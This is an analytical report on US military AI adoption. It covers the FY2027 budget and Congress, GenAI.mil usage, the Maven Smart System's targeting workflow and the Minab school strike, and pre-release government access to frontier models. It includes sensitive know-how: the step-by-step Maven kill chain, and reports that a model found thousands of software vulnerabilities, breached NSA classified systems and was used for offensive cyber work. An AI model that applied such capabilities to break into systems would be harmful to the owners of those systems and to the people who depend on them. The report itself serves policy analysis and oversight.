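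Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to produce, among other things, a roadmap for computing centres, a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise the buying procedures, start joint exchanges of data and models, introduce a training curriculum and begin setting up a reserve of outside experts. Both dates have passed, but agencies can finish much of this work without publishing anything, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence that an agency missed its deadline. Even an announcement would not show that buying had become any faster.

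The order is subject to the availability of appropriations. This clause is standard, but it matters here because only Congress can fund the computing centres the roadmap covers.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. This was 44 per cent more than the $1.01 trillion it had for 2026. The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Joint command and control refers to the networks that let one service's sensors pass targets to another service's weapons.

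By far the largest part, $46.0 billion, would go to what the Pentagon calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal". Another $6.8 billion would put AI into weapons, other systems and everyday work. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and a related network for directing fire would together get $2.3 billion, and AI research would get $2.2 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion or so would go to smaller items.

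The arsenal consists of computing power, most of it government-owned. The Pentagon would build regional centres at home and abroad, place some of them alongside its combatant commands, and buy container-sized computers for units in the field. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) justifies this partly by the "enduring strategic advantage" it would bring. It also argues that the Pentagon's current practice of buying scattered clusters of AI chips ad hoc is inefficient and too expensive to keep up, an argument that would hold even if the United States had no rivals.

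Some reports gave a different number. In May, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reported a request for $29.5 billion under the "AI Arsenal initiative". The $46 billion already includes this money. The Pentagon's list of budget lines divides the $46 billion into $29.5 billion for equipment bought by the secretary's office, $4.2 billion for equipment bought by the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, and $12.3 billion in operations money for the same agency.

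The other very large request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. The group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of 24,070 per cent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Pentagon describes most of the new money as a multi-year investment, so the annual increase is smaller than it looks. If spread evenly over five years, for instance, the request would come to about $11 billion a year, still nearly 50 times the 2026 figure.

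### How much is AI and how much is drones

Only a small part of the drone money is for AI. The Pentagon calls $53.6 billion of it "Drone Dominance" and divides that sum as follows.

| Purpose | Request, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones for use in the air, on land and at sea | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending bases and other sites against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Moving and supplying drones under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
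| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Training people to operate them | 4.3 | 8% |

The $4.5 billion for software and controls is the clearest AI spending in the table. Some of the drones and interceptors will carry their own AI, for example to recognise a target, but much of the money would go on airframes, sites and containers. Adding the $4.5 billion to the $58.5 billion gives about $63 billion for AI in a reasonably strict sense, although this includes command networks that would be useful without AI. About $50 billion of the drone request is not included in that total.

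The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) also includes $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as the Navy's refuelling drone and drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft.

Most of the AI money would also go on buildings and machines, since the arsenal makes up nearly four-fifths of the $58.5 billion. This is reasonable if computing power is scarcer than good models, but money spent this way does not pay for reorganising staffs around AI.

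### What depends on reconciliation

The Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion through the ordinary annual bills and $350 billion through reconciliation. The reconciliation request includes all $46 billion for the arsenal and all but $1 billion of the money for the DAWG. The AI and drone requests together come to $113.1 billion, of which at least $99.6 billion, or 88 per cent, depends on the reconciliation bill, which Congress has not passed.

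The Pentagon sought an additional $500 million for Hegseth's seven projects through reconciliation, as well as $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified.

Without reconciliation, the request for AI and joint command and control falls from $58.5 billion to at most $12.5 billion. That is about 1.1 per cent of the $1.1 trillion ordinary request, whereas $58.5 billion is 4 per cent of the full request. In October 2025, Paul Scharre put AI's share of American defence spending at roughly one per cent. He may have counted differently, but the ordinary request, in which AI had to compete with ships and salaries for funding, does not show the large increase that the $58.5 billion total suggests.

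Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, defended the arrangement to reporters. "We wouldn't ask for money if we didn't want it," he said, according to MeriTalk. He said officials had deliberately put critical priorities into reconciliation to have more freedom over how and when to spend the money. Officials also said these projects needed to move quickly.

Experience with the 2025 reconciliation act casts doubt on the claim about speed. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its money from the act almost a year after Congress passed it, a slower pace than with ordinary appropriations. The committee also points out that reconciliation money does not continue under a stopgap spending bill, while annual programmes do. Appropriators have an interest in criticising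 reconciliation because it bypasses their committees, but the obligation rate can be checked against the Treasury's records.

One-time money also creates a practical problem. It can pay for a computing centre, but the centre then needs electricity, staff and new chips for years, and small drones wear out or crash. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills.

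### What Congress has offered

The House Appropriations Committee would give the DAWG $1 billion, according to its *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. That matches the ordinary request but replaces none of the reconciliation money. It is less than two per cent of what the Pentagon wanted, but more than four times what the group had in 2026.

In November, Senate Republican appropriators released a bill that moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular spending, and their choice of which items to move shows their priorities. The sums in the table come from the committee's explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* and MeriTalk.

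| Item | Sought through reconciliation | In the Senate committee's bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear contracts for munitions | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 94% |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

If all three sums in the bill are part of the $69 billion, less than $16 billion is left for everything else the Pentagon sought through reconciliation, from space sensors to barracks repairs. The AI arsenal could then get at most about a third of the $46 billion sought for it, and only if the committee gave nothing to the other items.

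The committee's total is almost exactly what the administration requested in ordinary spending, so the committee had to take any money it added for missiles from something else. Defense Daily's *Kaine* mentions cuts to shipbuilding and to research and development. The committee's $3 billion for the DAWG is still a large increase. If it comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the group would have nearly 18 times its 2026 budget.

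None of this is law. A stopgap bill keeps government spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another short stopgap so that the new Congress can settle the final bills.

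Trump has insisted that his defence request "cannot be cut!", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that reconciliation appears to have reached a dead end. Republicans could pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes only while they hold both chambers. If they lost either, the administration would need support from Democrats, who have promised to scrutinise its contracts and investments.

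A stopgap is particularly bad for new programmes because it continues the previous year's funding level. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* points out that the $4.2 billion line had no money in 2025 or 2026, so a stopgap would keep it at zero unless Congress writes an exception. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) argues that the risk of a full-year stopgap has grown since the elections. The armed forces operated under one for the first time in fiscal 2025.

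### The cost of the Iran war

The war with Iran has tightened funding for the kind of software that commands already use. The administration requested an additional $67 billion for 2026 to cover operations against Iran, but Congress adjourned before the elections without a clear path to approving it. Until the request is funded, the services have to cover those operations from their existing budgets, starting with operations money.

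This money also pays for most of the software that commands buy, according to Lackey, whose company sells them planning software and would benefit if they had more to spend. His account is still plausible, because a command can easily save money by cancelling a subscription when fuel and repairs cost more than expected. The Navy's wartime cuts to exercises also weaken Hegseth's order to use AI in them, since the order has no effect on cancelled exercises.

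The war has also made missiles a higher funding priority than AI. Senate appropriators say that operations in 2026 showed how small American munitions stocks were, which helps explain why they would fund nearly all of the munitions contracts. Some weapons may appear in both the 2027 budget request and the request for extra money for Iran, since Pentagon officials told the Congressional Research Service (2026) or Congress that the extra money could cover items already in the budget. If so, approving one request would reduce the amount needed in the other, and might free some money for other things.

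### What an unfunded request says about incentives

A large request is good evidence that officials want something, but it reveals little about what they would give up to get it. In the ordinary budget, more money for AI means less for submarines or pay rises. Reconciliation money came on top of that budget, so the Pentagon could ask for AI, drones, missiles and barracks repairs without choosing between them.

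Officials may have sought AI funding through a party-line bill because it looked like the quickest route, as Congress had passed one the year before. They sought most of the Golden Dome money the same way, and Trump clearly wants Golden Dome. Their choice of bill therefore doesn't mean they didn't care about AI, and the request doesn't show whether they think AI is urgent or merely desirable.

Defense Daily reports that the White House asked for the next stopgap bill to include exceptions for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome. These requests indicate which programs it most wants to protect. The full list may also include AI computing. If it does not, officials who describe AI as a race will have given a battleship priority over AI computing.

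Legislators must see some military value in autonomy, or they would not multiply the DAWG's budget while cutting other research. But they would probably have given it more than six per cent of the reconciliation money if they had believed that the next year would decide a contest with China. They responded most strongly to a shortage that a war had just revealed, which suggests that Congress funds proven needs more readily than predicted ones.

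The orders can go ahead in the meantime because letting staff use a commercial model costs little, as the four agreements of 2025 showed. The failure of reconciliation would do little to stop the Pentagon from giving its staff new models every month, but it would hold back the computing centres and drones, which take years to build and are much harder for a rival to copy than a subscription.

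## What American forces have deployed and how they use it

More than half of the Pentagon's three million staff have opened GenAI.mil, and American commanders have fought a war with AI-assisted targeting. Supporters of early adoption can fairly call this a lead in access, but it becomes an advantage only if people use the tools for work that matters and the tools improve that work. Speed alone may not be enough, because staff can also produce bad plans and choose wrong targets quickly.

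### Office work on GenAI.mil

Staff use GenAI.mil much like a civilian chatbot, asking questions, uploading files and requesting summaries or drafts. The War Department announced at launch that the tool was approved at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, so staff may not put secret intelligence into it.

In May 2026 a War Department press release claimed that over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, writing "tens of millions" of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives a more precise total of more than 57 million prompts, citing a LinkedIn post by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The average user therefore wrote about nine prompts a month, which someone who relied on a chatbot could write in a morning.

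The average probably combines regular users with people who tried the tool once or twice. If a tenth of the users wrote nine-tenths of the prompts, those 130,000 people would have written nearly 400 each, or about 70 a month, and everyone else about five each over the whole period. The regular users would outnumber the 80,000 people who used the Pentagon's AI tools before GenAI.mil, but would make up only about four per cent of its staff.

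The number of users is an even poorer guide, because Hegseth told staff to log in. His letter introducing the portal said he expected "every member of the department" to do so (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The totals are also hard to reconcile. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a figure of 1.7 million users around the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon gave the same figure on 31 August, when it belatedly added ChatGPT and Grok (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). About three weeks later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total. For both to be right, some 300,000 people must have joined in September and every earlier user must have returned in the same week. More likely, the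 August total was out of date, or the weekly figure counts people once for each tool they open.

The figure for agents has a similar problem. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had created 100,000 of them, and Stanley still said "more than 100,000" two months later. The "hundreds of thousands" in the May press release may therefore refer to sessions, of which CDO Magazine reports more than 870,000. That would average about nine sessions per agent. Many of the agents do simple tasks. Google Cloud, whose software staff use to build them, gives examples such as drafting meeting notes, writing an award nomination and turning a large goal into a checklist.

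Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed official who says "I can't build agents" on GenAI.mil. The official probably means programs that act inside other software, since they also complain that the portal cannot work in an email inbox and has no API, the connection through which one program uses another. The official claims to do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but it describes the gap between civilian and government tools that Trump ordered agencies to close. A second official, who was more enthusiastic, refuses to look at work that the team has not run through AI at least once. Under such rules, people learn to use the tools, but usage figures also rise whether or not the work improves.

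Claims about time saved are more useful than head counts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave DefenseScoop (2026) the example of an annual report to Congress that staff can draft in five hours with AI instead of 200. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, describes an agent that cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick's team built both tools, so these are not independent measurements, but they are specific enough for someone else to check. Savings this large would also leave time for corrections. If a reviewer spent 50 hours fixing the report to Congress, the office would still save 145.

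The Pentagon has disclosed no error rates or internal assessment of quality, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, so outsiders don't know how much fixing the drafts need. About 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, roughly one user in 30. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that in early reviews, some users praised the portal for writing memos, slides and award packages, while others questioned whether it could do more than such basic tasks.

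The Government Accountability Office found that the CDAO, the office responsible for helping Pentagon staff use AI well, had filled three of its ten responsible-AI posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reports that a council meant to share good practice across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that more collaboration might have eased problems they ran into during that gap. This is a serious weakness if learning by use is the main reason to start early, because each office may be learning the same lessons separately.

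AI for some tasks specific to government is still at the trial stage. In October the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small-scale trial of AI for deciding how secret a piece of information is, to begin within six months. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. A mistake could expose a war plan, which may be why the Pentagon is starting small with this tool after giving everyone a chatbot at once.

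### What runs on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (whose AI arm makes Grok) and Reflection (a young company that Nvidia backs). Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are included largely for the computing services on which other companies' models run, so the eight agreements do not mean eight frontier models.

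The announcement also left out when the models would be available and what the Pentagon would pay. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). So in May the agreements established only that the companies had permission to deploy their models.

Michael gave a more definite account on 10 September, telling reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers, and that all the work on Maven had moved months before. He said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael is a party to the dispute with Anthropic, so his judgment of quality deserves some suspicion, but his remarks confirm that models from two of the eight companies are in classified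 use. He did not describe comparable use of models from Google or Reflection. GenAI.mil had not reached the classified networks by early July, when Stanley was still describing the move as a plan.

The switch shows that Maven can operate without any particular frontier model once a substitute is ready, but not how much the work would suffer with no language model at all. That depends on what the rest of the system does.

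### How the Maven Smart System works

Commanders now use Project Maven's results, along with much other intelligence, through the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research centre, describes the process in detail from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. A target such as a missile launcher would pass through it roughly like this:

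1. Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports feed one shared map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher.
3. An analyst checks the label and confirms or rejects it.
4. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike the launcher. An algorithm ranks them by such things as time to strike, distance and fuel.
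5. A person with authority chooses an option and orders the strike through the same screen.
6. Staff watch the effects through the same feeds.

People therefore decide whether the label is right and whether to attack. The software decides what they see first, and in what order.

Much of the time saved comes from putting data from separate systems in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and three per cent analysing it. Stanley said that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Frontier models contribute little to this part of the gain, which a force could get from good data engineering and older forms of AI.

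Palantir announced in November 2024, seven years after Project Maven began, that it would bring Claude, a language model, to classified networks. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* therefore overstates Claude's role by calling it Maven's "brain". A language model lets an analyst question the system in ordinary English, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test supports either number.

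The best evidence of efficiency comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, its targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, because nobody is jamming the feeds and the organisers know which targets are real. But the reduction was about a hundredfold, so the savings could be much smaller in war and still be large. The exercises are therefore stronger evidence that AI saves staff than the GenAI.mil figures.

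Maven is also the clearest case of American reliance on AI. Every combatant command uses it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems and is spreading to logistics and budgeting. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, a figure extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Far more people have opened GenAI.mil, but many of them could write their memos without it. A targeting staff that lost Maven would have to revive old systems and find people who still knew how to use them.

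### Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. CSIS, which dates the capture to February, cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the operation through a Palantir system. It doesn't name the system or explain what Claude did. Claude might have compared plans for the raid or summarised documents. The raid succeeded, but nobody can credit Claude with any part of that success without knowing what it did.

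Much more is known about the use of AI against Iran, although officials have confirmed less than the headlines suggest. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to sort information and decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said that humans made the final decision on what to attack and when. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, made a similar claim about smarter and faster decisions. A Pentagon memo of 9 March, described by Bloomberg (2026), made Maven a long-term programme, partly so that it could have rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for its performance. Maven was already in wide use against Iran by then. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how well it was working, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

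Most of the detail comes from press reports and unnamed sources. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority. The claim that Claude helped identify targets comes from similar sources.

The target counts come from several accounts, including CSIS, NDTV and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The averages below come from simple division.

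| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First six days | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| Once the campaign settled, after three weeks | Not given | 300 to 500 |
| First month | 13,000 | About 430 |

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as saying that AI was partly responsible for the "blistering" first day. But planners can prepare a list of opening targets long before a war, so the first day mostly shows how many strikes the forces could coordinate at once. The strike rate on later days better indicates how quickly they could find and approve new targets, though it also depends on aircraft, crews and missiles.

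It is hard to say how much of the pace is due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Cooper said the attack was twice the scale of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, when Maven did not exist. The two comparisons may measure different things, such as how fast staff can process targets and the size of the whole assault. If Cooper is right about the size, a tenfold increase in the software's speed did not make the attack ten times larger.

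### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. By late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for choosing targets. Others reviewed the building in later years but did not correct the main database,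 which still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in February 2026.

In earlier wars, staff took hours to check a proposed target list. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in minutes with Maven's help, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that study the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab school site. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not.

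Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. No published evidence suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose to attack by itself, so this is a reasonable defence of the software, though it does little to defend how people used it. In the West Point experiment, cadets sometimes accepted wrong advice from a machine. At Minab, if the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, although nobody had established that the software would warn them. This mistake is harder to catch than accepting wrong advice, because there is no advice on the screen to question.

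Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very probably right, but a person who has minutes to approve a target, and sees only a database entry that marks it as a base, lacks the time and information to decide well.

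The missiles might have hit the school even without AI, because the wrong label was in the database before Maven was used, and slower human reviews had failed to correct it. But an analyst with several hours might have opened a recent image and seen the football pitch. The evidence best supports the conclusion that AI let the campaign move faster than its checks, while the error itself came from people and badly connected records. That does not excuse whoever set the pace. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and that finding concerns American responsibility regardless of the software's role.

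### Whether the results are better

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because people can check the AI's labels on screen. That doesn't show that they check them well, and Minab is a strong counterexample. To show that quality has not fallen, the Pentagon would have to publish something like the share of strikes that hit what their planners intended, with and without Maven.

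Faster decisions have not proved decisive in the war as a whole. The United States had a far stronger military than Iran and struck 13,000 targets in a month. Yet nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to unnamed sources in an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with victory.

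His criticism is fair, but the lack of a victory does not show that AI made American forces less effective. Firepower alone also failed to settle wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and a slower campaign might have achieved even less. Speed might also matter more in a war with China, where ships and mobile launchers could move before a slow staff had approved a strike. The Iran war does undermine the idea that deciding faster than an enemy is usually enough to win, because American forces seem to have run short of useful targets while they still had the means to find them.

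American forces introduced Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined strikes there. He found no evidence that the algorithms reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm rose. The military keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms, so his comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of more frequent strikes or looser rules. His findings are a reason to doubt claims that AI makes war more precise, but weaker evidence that AI increased the harm.

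Shabibi also retells a case from the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, in which Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but finding it sooner did not help anyone determine whether its passengers were a threat.

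Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing tasks will only make the same mistake faster. He recommends assessing each operation afterwards and asking suppliers for tools that look for civilians, which militaries rarely do. Since Minab, Palantir has given Maven a feature of this kind that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has disclosed what they were, but if any were schools or hospitals, AI will have prevented a disaster that faster targeting alone would have made more likely.

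## Government access to models before their release

GenAI.mil and Maven mostly run models that civilian customers can already buy. Some agencies now get access from developers before a model's public release, which is the earliest an agency can adopt a model without building its own.

Getting a model a few weeks early can be far more useful in cyber operations than in routine office work, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software gives its first holder time to repair its own systems or break into other people's. This became a practical concern in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the model could find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and shared it with selected organisations so that they could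 repair their systems first.

### Testing a model and using it

Officials may evaluate a model to learn what it can do and how dangerous its release would be, or they may use it for their agency's missions, such as defending networks or breaking into them. A developer may welcome an evaluation but object to its model being used in a mission.

Many American evaluations go through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with it since 2024, so every major American frontier developer now takes part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

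Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). Experts from other agencies can join the testing through a task force that CAISI convenes (NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). These arrangements improve the tests. If a model refuses to hack anything, testers learn little about what a thief could do after removing its safeguards. But a military hacking unit would also want a model that rarely refuses and runs on a classified network. A realistic test may also reveal flaws in real software that someone could exploit immediately.

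The National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have moved from testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to something closer to using it. The agency, part of the Pentagon, both breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones. It was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations to get Mythos Preview. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first tried the model on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then, according to the Financial Times, began exploring offensive operations.

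Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to the same Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", but the NSA's work with Mythos was exempt. The exemption is good evidence that officials valued the model, because exempting one of the Pentagon's own agencies undercut their position in the dispute.

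La Jornada Net's *Mythos, la IA que humilló a la NSA* relays an Economist report in which Senator Mark Warner recounts a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. According to Warner, Rudd said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If this third-hand account is accurate, the NSA had an urgent defensive reason to want the model. But the significance of the result depends heavily on whether the testers started Mythos inside the network, and Warner's recollection isn't enough to establish that.

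Reports also differ on how far the offensive work has gone. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and The Decoder describe offensive use, while TechRepublic says it is unclear whether anyone has used the model in live operations. In August the New York Times reported, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This suggests that evaluation is hard to separate from use, because an agency testing whether a model can find a way into a foreign network may learn one from the test.

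### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

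Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government could have access long before the public does. If the partners get the model two months before the public, for instance, the government could get it up to three months before.

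Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security and "use". A strict limit on use could stop an agency from using a model operationally when it was given access only to evaluate it, but the order leaves the details to the framework. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for releasing a model.

Developers can't avoid the NSA's judgement of a model by declining to share it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote on X that a company cannot see or contest the classified test used to label a model as "covered". The label carries no formal penalty, so any harm to a company would come from how officials and customers react.

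A draft from May offered the government up to 90 days of access before a model's release. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Trump cancelled the signing after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days, saying companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

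The shorter window probably harms defenders more than attackers. Suppose an agency finds 300 serious flaws in its networks on the first day, and its engineers can repair five a day. They need 60 days to repair them all, so half remain after 30. An intruder needs only one usable flaw and might exploit it within a week. Repairs can continue while only trusted partners have the model, so the loss to defenders depends on how long that stage lasts. Still, officials who cared most about repairs would have had good reason to fight for the 90 days, but the companies' release schedules took priority.

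### What developers have agreed since

The White House said it finished the framework on time, and it briefed companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) adds Google. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

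Most of what outsiders know comes from people at the briefings who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which a company runs itself and does not let others download. The models must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the government would restrict which employees could open a model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials asked companies for models close to release, not early versions. These rules suit a short evaluation by a small team but would hinder a large hacking operation.

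Agreeing to a framework is also easier than handing over a model. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it.

The clearest cases of early access came before the framework existed. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launching it on 26 June, and limited the launch to a small group of partners at their request. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after the administration approved the release.

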